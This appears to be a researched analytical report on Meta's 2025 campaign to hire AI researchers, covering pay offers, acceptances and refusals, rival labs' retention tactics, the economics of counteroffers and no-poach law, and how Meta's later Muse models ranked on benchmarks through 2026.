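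Beyer's denial applied only to himself and his two colleagues, and Bosworth's left open the possibility of nine-figure packages. Axios reported offers that could exceed $100 million in the first year alone, but in total pay rather than just a signing bonus. Altman may have been loosely describing the same offers. The difference still matters to a recruit, because a year's mix of cash and shares depends on staying, while a signing bonus is cash on arrival.

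WIRED reported pay packages of up to $300 million over four years. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Stone said such statements were false and that people had "misrepresented" Meta's pay packages "all over the place". Zuckerberg told Lessin only that many of the specifics were inaccurate. Neither provided a corrected figure. Their denials are a reason to doubt the exact amounts reported, but they do not show that the actual amounts were small.

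Reports about named people are easier to check, because those people and their former employers can dispute them. Bloomberg reported in July that Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's AI models, was worth more than $200 million over several years. The report about Deitke described two successive offers and included the size of the first-year payment, and he took the job. Both reports still relied on journalists' sources rather than documents.

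The report about Tulloch is harder to judge. Stone called the *Journal*'s description "inaccurate and ridiculous", but a few days earlier he had told WIRED that Meta had made offers to a handful of people at Thinking Machines and that one was sizable, though he said the details were wrong. So there was a large offer, but Stone and the *Journal* disagree about its size. They may partly disagree about whether to count bonuses and share gains that Tulloch might never have received.

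Meta's accounts are consistent with some very large packages. Share-based pay rose by about $3.7 billion in 2025. If Meta had hired 20 people that July on $75 million a year each, they would have cost about $750 million by the end of December, or about a fifth of the increase.

The table starts with the best-supported figure and ends with the weakest.

| Payment or offer | Reported amount | Who reported it | Dispute or limitation |
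|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in Scale AI | About $14.3 billion | Meta's accounts ($13.79 billion of it) and Scale's law firm | Covers a stake in a company as well as Wang's move |
| Matt Deitke, accepted | $250 million over four years | *The New York Times* | No contract made public |
| Ruoming Pang, accepted | More than $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Unnamed sources |
| Andrew Tulloch, refused | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | *The Wall Street Journal* | Meta called it inaccurate but acknowledged one sizable offer |
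| Top packages in general | Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED | Meta called it false |
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million | Sam Altman | Bosworth and Beyer denied it |

### Who accepted

Zuckerberg's June 30 memo is the best starting point for counting the recruits, because Meta itself named them. The table adds Wang and Friedman, whom Zuckerberg introduced in the memo as leaders, and recruits identified in other reports by early August 2025.

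| Former employer | Hires, at least | Names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | Trapit Bansal, Lucas Beyer, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Alexander Kolesnikov, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Xiaohua Zhai, Shengjia Zhao |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Jack Rae, Pei Sun |
| Anthropic | 2 | Anton Bakhtin, Joel Pobar |
| Apple | 1 | Ruoming Pang |
| Scale AI | 1 | Alexandr Wang |
| Safe Superintelligence | 1 | Daniel Gross |
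| Sesame | 1 | Johan Schalkwyk |
| Vercept | 1 | Matt Deitke |
| NFDG (investment fund) | 1 | Nat Friedman |

These are minimum numbers. Jin and Hagey also counted "at least 10" recruits from OpenAI and at least two from Anthropic, but gave no total for Google DeepMind, so that row is probably the least complete. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, put the number of senior recruits from the three leading labs at about 20 by the end of June. If that is right, the table is missing at least six. It also leaves out the colleagues who followed Wang from Scale, and people whose hiring became known only after they had started work. Reporters pay more attention to well-known researchers, so the count overstates their share of the recruits.

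Even so, OpenAI's lead in the table is probably real. Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. Most of the people it contacted did not join, but these figures don't give an acceptance rate, because being contacted is not the same as receiving an offer. In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, one of those who joined from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new lab.

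Both recruits from Anthropic had previously spent years at Meta, as Tulloch had. Former employees already know a company's software and many of its people, so they have less to learn and can judge its promises better. They may also have been easier for Zuckerberg to reach. However, two people are too few to establish a pattern.

### Why people refused

People familiar with the refusals told Jin and Hagey that the researchers who stayed at OpenAI believed it was closest to artificial general intelligence, a system smarter than people at most tasks. The researchers also wanted to work at a smaller company and disliked the thought of their research going mainly into a product driven by advertising.

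Their first reason makes hiring more expensive for a lab that is behind. A researcher who wants to help build the first such system will prefer the lab that seems most likely to build it, even for less money. A trailing lab has to pay more than a leading one for the same person, and the difference grows as its prospects look worse. This may be one reason Meta's offers were so far above ordinary pay. Zuckerberg's promise of more compute per researcher partly addressed this problem by giving candidates a reason to think Meta could catch up.

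According to WIRED, some people at Thinking Machines found Meta's product plans uninspiring. This objection was hard to answer because Meta's advertising business, which paid for the chips and the pay packages, also suggested what the models would be for. WIRED's sources also mentioned doubts about Wang's leadership and his limited experience. Such doubts are hard to remove with higher pay, because recruits would still be working for him.

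Researchers' loyalty to their current leaders also hurt Meta's recruiting. Murati's colleagues at OpenAI had known her as someone with little ego, and at Thinking Machines even senior researchers had the plain title "Member of Technical Staff". Many researchers there had already left well-paid jobs to follow her. Goldman, writing in mid-June before most of the reported figures came out, also found that several people had rejected Meta in favor of OpenAI or Anthropic.

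Researchers also had financial reasons to refuse. Shares in a startup can grow far more than shares in a company as large as Meta. Suppose a co-founder owned 2 percent of Thinking Machines, a stake worth $240 million at the company's $12 billion valuation. By late 2025 the company was discussing a new investment at a $50 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026), which would make the same 2 percent worth $1 billion, before allowing for any new shares. Meta was already worth more than $1 trillion and would have had to quadruple in value for its shares to grow as much.

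Startup shares are much riskier because they are hard to sell and can become worthless. In 2026 TechCrunch was still giving Thinking Machines' valuation as $12 billion, so the higher price remained hypothetical. Fortune argued that young labs could not match the pay at large companies. Meta's offer was better for someone who needed money soon or doubted the startup's prospects, but even several hundred million dollars from Meta might have been a poor trade for someone who expected the startup to succeed.

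Views on safety probably mattered most at Anthropic, where all seven co-founders remained in August 2025. Many of them had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, through effective altruism, a movement that took an early interest in the danger that AI could escape human control. Someone who joined Anthropic because of that danger would have little reason to move to a company mainly concerned that its own models were too weak. But this is an inference from the founders' backgrounds, and Anthropic's valuation had also reached $170 billion, which gave them a strong financial reason to stay. A company's stated commitment to safety did not keep everyone from joining Meta. SSI also describes safety as central to its work, and Sutskever refused Meta, but Gross accepted.

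The reasons reported in the press also tend to flatter the people who refused and the companies that kept them. Turning down a fortune for a mission sounds better than turning it down for shares that might be worth more. Some researchers stayed because Meta's rivals made counteroffers, and those who got a large raise could describe staying as loyalty. The clearest reason to treat these explanations with caution is that some people who refused later accepted.

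### Tulloch changes his mind

Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025, a few months after turning down Meta's offer. Reuters reported that a spokesperson for the startup had told *The Wall Street Journal* he "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". Nobody has disclosed what Meta paid him. Articles that call him a $1.5 billion hire use the disputed figure from the offer he refused. He may have accepted a similar amount or much less.

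He was the first person Meta hired from Thinking Machines, which Zuckerberg had earlier tried and failed to buy. Refusals in July 2025 often proved temporary. By the spring of 2026, Meta had hired seven of the startup's founding members, according to TechCrunch, although Thinking Machines had also recruited several senior researchers from Meta. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and then joined Meta that August.

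Tulloch did not stay at Meta long. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported his departure on September 9, 2026, citing one person briefed on the matter. Tulloch had worked in TBD Lab. The source said he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant, which it did the day before the report. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed this.

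He had been at Meta for about 11 months. If his shares vested evenly over six years, the period in the offer he refused, he would have earned about 15 percent of them and given up the rest, though Anthropic may have made up the difference. TNW had reported the previous month that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry, so money may have drawn him there too. No outlet had explained why he left, and the day after the news broke, his personal website still listed him at TBD Lab, "working on superintelligence".

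## How rival labs tried to keep their people

OpenAI lost more researchers to Meta in the summer of 2025 than any other lab did, and it responded mainly by raising pay. Google DeepMind had begun raising pay for its most sought-after people before Meta's campaign began, and its British contracts let it delay some departures. Anthropic refused to match offers made to individual employees.

### OpenAI's memo, awards and shares

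On June 28, 2025, after Meta had hired eight OpenAI researchers in two weeks, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to the staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He wrote that he and Altman were "recalibrating" pay and talking to people who had offers from Meta, but that he would not keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others". *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* (Shibu, 2025) quotes the message from a copy that WIRED obtained.

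Chen also thought OpenAI had become too absorbed in product releases and called the skirmishes with Meta a "side quest", as The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reported. Most of the company was about to take a week off to recover from long hours. Another executive warned that Meta would use the break to press people to decide quickly while they were away from colleagues.

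A few days later, Altman wrote to the staff that Meta's actions felt "somewhat distasteful", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* quotes the best-known line of his message, "missionaries will beat mercenaries", meaning that people who believe in what they are building will do better than people who work for the highest bidder. He added that Meta had missed its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". In the same message, he said OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organization, according to Gizmodo.

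Reuters reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had previously made counteroffers to some researchers who were considering a move to Safe Superintelligence, with bonuses of $2 million plus at least $20 million in extra shares. In August, just before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave what Altman called "special one-time awards" to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its full-time staff. It would pay the awards quarterly for two years, in cash, shares or both, according to Mezha's *OpenAI to pay multi-million dollar bonuses to individual employees*. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* put the awards in the mid-single-digit millions of dollars for top researchers and the hundreds of thousands for engineers. A researcher with a $5 million award would receive $625,000 a quarter and would presumably lose half the total by leaving after a year.

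These were retention grants rather than counteroffers. Meta had reportedly contacted more than 100 people at OpenAI, so most of the 1,000 recipients probably had no offer from it. Paying them fit Chen's promise of fairness, but it also meant that OpenAI spent money on people who were not about to leave.

OpenAI also changed how soon new employees owned their shares. Technology companies usually have a "vesting cliff", so someone who leaves in the first year gets no shares. OpenAI cut the wait from 12 months to six in April 2025, before Meta's campaign, and dropped it in December, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). If a recruit has $4.8 million in shares that vest monthly over four years and leaves after five months, they now keep $500,000 in shares that they would previously have lost. The change therefore helps recruiting more than retention,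 since employees lose less by leaving early. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in summer 2025, and people involved in its hiring told reporters that more candidates then accepted its offers, according to *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* (HR Grapevine, 2025).

OpenAI's total share-based pay grew fastest before Meta's campaign, which suggests that Meta did not start the rise. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites The Information's figure of $4.4 billion for 2024, which was more than five times the previous year's figure and more than OpenAI's revenue. For 2025 OpenAI expected $6 billion, about 36 percent more, or an average of $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2026). The two totals come from different news reports and may not count the same things, and some of the cost of the August awards comes later because they run into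 2027.

Relative to revenue, OpenAI's share-based pay actually fell in 2025, to 46.2 percent. That was still far above Google's 14.6 percent and Facebook's 5.9 percent before they listed on the stock market, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes $1.5 million as the top retention bonus at OpenAI, which looks like a confusion with the average share award.)

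Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, so OpenAI also helped staff sell some of theirs. In August, Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion worth. Such sales take away one attraction of Meta's offers, which was money a recruit could use immediately, but they also give employees less reason to stay until the company goes public.

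In December 2025 Chen said on a podcast that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of them had refused, according to *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (Roytburg, 2025). He suggested that they stayed more out of conviction than because OpenAI had matched Meta's money. He had not heard even those with offers predict that Meta would be first to artificial general intelligence. However, his direct reports are senior people with a lot invested in OpenAI, and other researchers there had accepted Meta's offers.

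### How a counteroffer sets pay

Suppose a researcher earns $30 million over the length of a contract and is worth $60 million to the present employer and $80 million to Meta. Meta offers $35 million and the employer matches it. The bidding continues until the employer reaches $60 million, the most the researcher is worth to it. Meta then wins with slightly more than $60 million and doesn't have to go to $80 million, because nobody is bidding against it. If the employer is willing to go to $70 million, the researcher still moves, but Meta pays the researcher about $10 million more.

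*Equilibrium Wage Dispersion with Worker and Employer Heterogeneity* (Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin, 2002) models a whole labor market with this kind of bidding. In the model, a failed offer can still raise pay. A company that values the researcher at 45 cannot win, but it can force the employer to raise pay from 30 to 45. Meta's many failed approaches at OpenAI may have had this effect. The model also implies that the researcher might accept somewhat less than 60 from Meta, because later offers could push pay there as high as 80, while the old employer would never go above 60.

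Edward Lazear's *Raids and Offer Matching* (1986) considers what each bidder knows about the person. The current employer has usually seen more of the researcher's work. Suppose one researcher is worth 80 to either company and another is worth 40, and Meta cannot tell them apart. If Meta offers each of them 60, the employer matches the offer for the better one and lets the other go, so Meta pays 60 for someone worth 40. A raid makes sense only if the raider is well informed or can make much better use of the person than the current employer can. In his remark about Meta's list, Altman was in effect claiming that Meta had made this mistake. But well-known researchers publish papers and have reputations, so Meta could judge them better than most employers can judge an outsider.

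Other costs and motives change the most that each company will bid.

| Situation | Meta's limit | Employer's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 60 | Moves for just over 60 |
| Employer would also lose 10 from what Meta learns | 80 | 70 | Moves for just over 70 |
| Meta also values the employer's loss at 10 | 90 | 60 | Moves for just over 60 |
| The same, but the researcher's work is worth only 55 to Meta | 65 | 60 | Moves for just over 60 |
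| Matching would cost the employer 20 in raises for colleagues | 80 | 40 | Moves for just over 40 |
| Hiring would cost Meta 25 in raises for its own staff | 55 | 60 | Stays for about 55 |

If Meta values a competitor's loss of a researcher, that usually doesn't change the price, which depends on the most the losing company would pay. It matters when the two companies value the researcher's work almost equally, because Meta can then win someone who would have been more useful at their current lab.

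Raises for colleagues can matter more than the counteroffer itself. If 40 people hear about one counteroffer and each get an extra $500,000, keeping that one person costs an additional $20 million. Apple seems to have faced this problem with Ruoming Pang, who led one of its teams. Meta offered him a package that exceeded Apple's pay scale for everyone except its chief executive, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Apple made no counteroffer.

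The model also gives a monetary value to the commitment of Altman's missionaries. If a researcher would need an extra 25 to leave OpenAI, Meta's 80 is worth only 55 to them, and OpenAI can keep them for about that much. A lab that persuades its staff that it has the best mission, or the best chance of success, can keep them with smaller counteroffers. This gives leaders a financial reason to talk about the mission, even if they sincerely believe in it.

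### Google DeepMind's grants and waiting periods

Google DeepMind relied on pay and contract terms, most of which were in place before June 2025. In May 2025, Reuters reported that DeepMind had offered top researchers as much as $20 million a year and given AI researchers shares outside the usual annual cycle. It had also shortened vesting on some awards from four years to three. For a $12 million award, that raises the yearly payment from $3 million to $4 million. But the award then gives the researcher a reason to stay for only three years, so Google has to replace it sooner.

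DeepMind also used noncompete clauses in Britain, where it has its headquarters. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that these clauses barred some staff there from working for a competitor after they left. The ban commonly lasted six months, including for researchers working on Gemini, and a year for some senior staff. DeepMind kept paying them during that time. Google said it used noncompetes selectively. English courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary, but in late 2025 the British government asked for views on restricting or banning them.

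A waiting period reduces what a rival will pay. If 25 of the 80 that Meta would gain from hiring a researcher comes from knowledge of Gemini's current methods that goes stale during the wait, Meta will pay at most 55. The researcher then stays at DeepMind and earns less than if Meta could have hired them immediately. Researchers choosing a first employer can foresee this, so noncompetes probably make DeepMind less attractive to join.

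These measures did not stop people from leaving. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to figures from the data company Zeki cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. That summer Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, joined OpenAI. Google had rehired him only in 2024, through its deal with Character AI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's exit.

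Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures from DeepMind, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. Morale had also suffered. People who had joined to do open-ended science were building products for Google, and since 2025 DeepMind had delayed some strategically sensitive papers by six months. The delays kept competitors from learning its methods, but they may also have made it harder to keep researchers, who value publishing their work promptly.

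### Why Anthropic would not match

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's pay policy on the *Big Technology Podcast* at the end of July 2025. He had told all staff in a Slack message that the company would not compromise its "principles of fairness" to respond to individual offers, according to Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. Anthropic assigns each recruit a non-negotiable level, which determines their pay. Amodei argued that someone did not deserve ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick them.

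Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei also thought matching the offers would "destroy" the company's culture. He said Meta's approaches had unified the staff and claimed that many employees "wouldn't even talk" to Zuckerberg. Amodei had an interest in presenting the episode this way, but the list of known recruits broadly supports him, since it includes only two people from Anthropic and ten from OpenAI.

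The policy also has a less idealistic justification. *To Match or Not to Match?* (Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2004) considers employees who can decide how hard to look for other jobs. If an employer always matches outside offers, even employees who don't want to leave have a reason to collect them. Credibly refusing to match removes that reason. The employer loses a few people it could profitably have kept, but it avoids paying to match offers that employees sought only to get a raise. The refusal has to be consistent, because a secret exception that becomes known encourages other employees to seek one.

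Anthropic could keep fixed levels and still pay well by raising a whole level at once, which would be fair by Amodei's standard but very expensive. Its quickly rising shares also helped it keep people, so the policy has never had a hard test. A company with the same policy and falling shares might lose its best people.

### What the retention figures measure

At Anthropic, 80 percent of employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). Commentators cite Anthropic's figure more often than any other in the company's favor. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* called the result particularly notable because Amodei would not match Zuckerberg's offers.

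But the rates don't measure how well that refusal worked, because they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, and SignalFire published them in May 2025, before Meta's campaign. The firm used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and sometimes forget to update. It could not separate Meta's AI researchers from its other employees, so the 64 percent describes the whole company. Anthropic was also small in those years. With 200 hires, chance could easily shift the rate by three points, so its lead over DeepMind means little, but its lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

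SignalFire also found that about eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for each one who went the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. Such ratios depend on the companies' relative sizes. If DeepMind had ten times as many engineers as Anthropic, and every engineer at either company was equally likely to move to the other, the ratio would be ten to one. SignalFire acknowledged part of this, noting that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff was "ripe for movement".

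The Zeki figures that Nolan reported are more recent and cover only research and advanced engineering. They include 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki identified these people from public information, so it probably missed some.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years, hires of 2021 to early 2023 (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% (whole company) |
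| Hires per departure (Nolan) | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |
| Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) | 152% | 97% | 27% | No figure |

Hires per departure is a poor measure of loyalty, because it rises whenever a company hires more. Two labs with 1,000 researchers each might both lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 and the other 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20, although each lost 10% of its researchers.

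The growth rates can be used to roughly correct the ratios. If a lab makes *R* hires per departure and its staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year, its departures equal *g*/(*R* − 1) of its starting staff. Assuming that both companies grew at their average rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 percent of its starting staff and OpenAI about 21 percent. Anthropic still looks much better, but by a factor of about three rather than the nearly four suggested by the raw ratios. Anthropic's shares were also gaining value so fast that neither set of figures can separate the effect of Amodei's policy from the effect of money.

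Even in 2025, the year of its hiring campaign, Meta's ratio of 3 was lower than OpenAI's. But Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that, across the whole company, two engineers joined Meta for each one who left, the best result among the large technology companies in SignalFire's data.

### Why the labs cannot simply agree to stop

Every lab would save money if they all stopped recruiting from one another. In the earlier example, the researcher would stay in a job paying 30 instead of moving to one paying 60, and their work would be worth 60 to their current lab instead of 80 to the other. The labs' savings would come out of the researcher's pay.

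US antitrust law treats an agreement of this kind between competing employers as illegal when it isn't part of a broader legitimate collaboration. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised to stop. A related case that year concerned Pixar and Lucasfilm, which had also agreed not to raise an offer to the other's employee if the current employer made a counteroffer. That agreement ruled out the kind of bidding that would have raised the researcher's pay from 30 to 60.

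About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, and the companies paid a total of $435 million to settle it, or roughly $6,800 a person before legal fees. Facebook was not one of those companies. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, stated in the case that Google had asked Facebook in 2008 to limit its recruiting of Google staff and that she had refused. In late 2010, Google responded to losing people to Facebook by giving a 10 percent raise to its entire workforce of more than 20,000, most of whom Facebook had never tried to hire.

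Two companies working on a joint project can legally agree not to hire each other's staff if the project reasonably needs that protection. A company can also decide by itself not to recruit from a competitor or, like Anthropic, not to match offers. Anthropic and OpenAI would be taking a serious legal risk if they agreed with each other not to match offers. Since 2016 the Justice Department has warned that it may criminally prosecute no-hire agreements that are not part of a joint project, although its first trials on such charges, in 2022 and 2023, ended in acquittals.

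Unlike DeepMind in London, California labs cannot use noncompetes to make departing researchers wait before joining a rival. State law bans most noncompetes, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed outside the state. A California court might therefore refuse to enforce the waiting period against a DeepMind researcher who moves from London to San Francisco, though an English court could still enforce it.

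Employers can still sue over trade secrets, as Apple has done with OpenAI. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Even if Apple wins, its former employees can presumably keep their new jobs.

### Pay and departures in late 2026

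Pay remained high after Meta's campaign. In November 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) put Anthropic's cost at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. That average presumably includes shares. Anthropic had refused to bid for individuals, yet its staff as a whole had become about as expensive as any in the industry. Labs were also spending heavily on recruiting. SignalFire (2026) found that recruiting and personnel staff made up 9.2 percent of the workforce at six AI labs, a larger share than at the big technology companies.

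A source told Axios in August that Amodei was concerned about recruits who came to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. Earlier employees had joined when the company was worth far less and the risk was greater, so their choice was better evidence that they believed in the mission. Once a lab becomes the most lucrative place to work, it can't easily tell which recruits share that belief.

Some researchers hurried to earn as much as possible because they expected AI systems to take over more of the work of building models, which would weaken researchers' bargaining position. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the startup that summer, citing her health and a wish for a narrower role. The Information then reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which could reduce labs' need to compete for researchers if it succeeds.

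Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press put the company's value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion, about ten times its $170 billion valuation in the summer of 2025. An employee who had turned down Meta while holding $10 million in Anthropic shares at the earlier valuation would have had about $100 million, before dilution from newly issued shares. Very few of Meta's offers could have matched that, so staying turned out to be a good financial decision.

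Shares also do less to keep staff after a company lists, because employees no longer have to wait for a chance to sell, although companies usually bar them from selling for the first few months. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that newly rich employees would leave. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special class of employee shares that carry votes on a few matters but no financial rights. These shares might strengthen some people's attachment to the company but will not make leaving costly. Offering more money than rivals does little to keep employees who already have enough and want to run something themselves. Google had that problem in August 2026, when Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and an employee of 27 years, left with three senior colleagues to start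 a company.

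## What Meta had gained by the end of 2026

Reports of resignations from Meta's new laboratory began within about two months of Zuckerberg's announcement. *The AI Researchers That Mark Zuckerberg Lured to Work for Him* (Christian) relayed an August 2025 WIRED report that Avi Verma, Ethan Knight and Rishabh Agarwal were leaving. Verma and Knight were returning to OpenAI, from which Meta had recruited them. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) found that the losses were smaller than they looked. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that Verma and Agarwal had never started in TBD Lab. Only Knight had worked there, and he stayed less than a month.

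One early exit is unremarkable for a team that Meta assembled in a few weeks. Agarwal also praised the lab as he left, writing that its "talent and compute density" had made the decision hard. Zuckerberg had been offering candidates much the same thing.

### A hiring pause and 600 job cuts

In the same month, Meta stopped most hiring for MSL. According to a memo that Field read, the pause was temporary, exempted "business critical" roles and gave managers time to plan for 2026. Wang's staff would meet weekly to consider exceptions. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the pause and a simultaneous reorganization "mundane". He was mostly right, since Meta hired Tulloch only two months later and kept raising its spending. But Meta was planning its headcount after it had already made nine-figure offers, so it had probably hired faster than it could organize.

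In the reorganization, Wang dissolved the AGI Foundations unit and moved its staff into the four new groups. He described FAIR as "an innovation engine for MSL" whose ideas TBD Lab would use in its large training runs. FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, had left in May.

On October 22, 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, which had roughly 3,000 employees that year. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure group, but not TBD Lab. There is little public evidence of friction over pay between the well-paid newcomers and colleagues whose teams had just shrunk. The people who resigned in August declined to comment or gave vague reasons.

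LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, left on November 20 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, about 12 years after he started FAIR. He had little involvement in the later Llama models, so his departure probably hurt Meta's long-term research much more than its next model.

### How good the Muse models were

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from MSL, on April 8, 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Unlike Llama 4, it was a reasoning model. It entered the top five of the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates from tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* called its scores solid but lower than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A year earlier, Llama 4 Maverick had ranked 15th of 101 on Epoch AI's index, so Meta's standing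 had recovered considerably.

On September 2, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its fourth Muse Spark model in five months. The strongest version scored 62 on the Intelligence Index and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). At that point only Meta's partners could use it.

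Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on October 12. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Developers could buy access to Muse Wonder, but Meta offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of Muse Code, its programming tool.

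Meta's score fell from 62 to 56 because the tests had become harder. Two days after the release of Muse Spark 1.3, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a science test that the best models had nearly mastered, added harder tasks and gave more weight to questions that it keeps private. It made the last change to prevent "gaming", in which developers tune a model to known tests.

On October 27, the firm rebuilt the index again, so that private questions or answers made up 60 percent of it. Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Unless the firm left Meta's Muse Wonder Full out of the overall ranking, that model scored no more than 50, at least eight points behind Opus 5.5 and seven behind GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks earlier, it had been two points behind Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

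Meta's models may have done worse on the new index because they were weak at scientific work, which is much more demanding in this version. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also did worse, and its biggest shortfalls were in scientific research tasks and very hard academic questions. Chinese and other open-weight models were 12 points behind the leader on the new index, up from three on the previous version. Another possible explanation, given Meta's conduct in the Chatbot Arena, is that the company had tuned its models to the older, more public tests. Muse Wonder Full did lead one of the nine tests, which covers reasoning about long documents.

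By November the best model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Muse Wonder scored 44. The table's first row uses Epoch AI's index and the other rows use successive versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so the scores do not form a single trend.

| Date | Meta's model | Rank | Result against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 15th of 101 | 132 on Epoch AI's scale |
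| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Top five | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September 2, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 3rd | 62, behind two Claude models |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Joint 2nd | 56 against 58 |
| October 27, 2026 | Muse Wonder Full, new tests | 6th at best | At most 50 against 58 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | No figure | 44 against 65 |

The 21-point gap in the last row somewhat overstates Meta's distance from the frontier, because Muse Wonder is not the company's strongest model. However, it is the one other businesses can build on, and it was poor value. It cost $6.95 per task to run on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task.

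Meta did better with small models. On November 9 it released Muse Ember, which scored 36 at 14 cents per task. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 41 cents per task for the same score. Muse Ember scored only eight points below Muse Wonder at about a fiftieth of the cost. It had less factual knowledge than similar models and left 64 percent of the questions unanswered on a test of such knowledge, though this kept its rate of invented answers low. It also did better in Muse Code than the small Anthropic and OpenAI models did in those companies' own programming tools.

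Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Muse Ember for "the work agents repeat all day", such as sorting requests and extracting facts from documents. Cheap models suit Meta because it has to serve an enormous number of people without charging most of them. They also fit the quick everyday assistant that Zuckerberg had wanted before the campaign. Meta probably did not need the most expensive researchers in the industry to build them, although techniques developed for large models often improve small ones.

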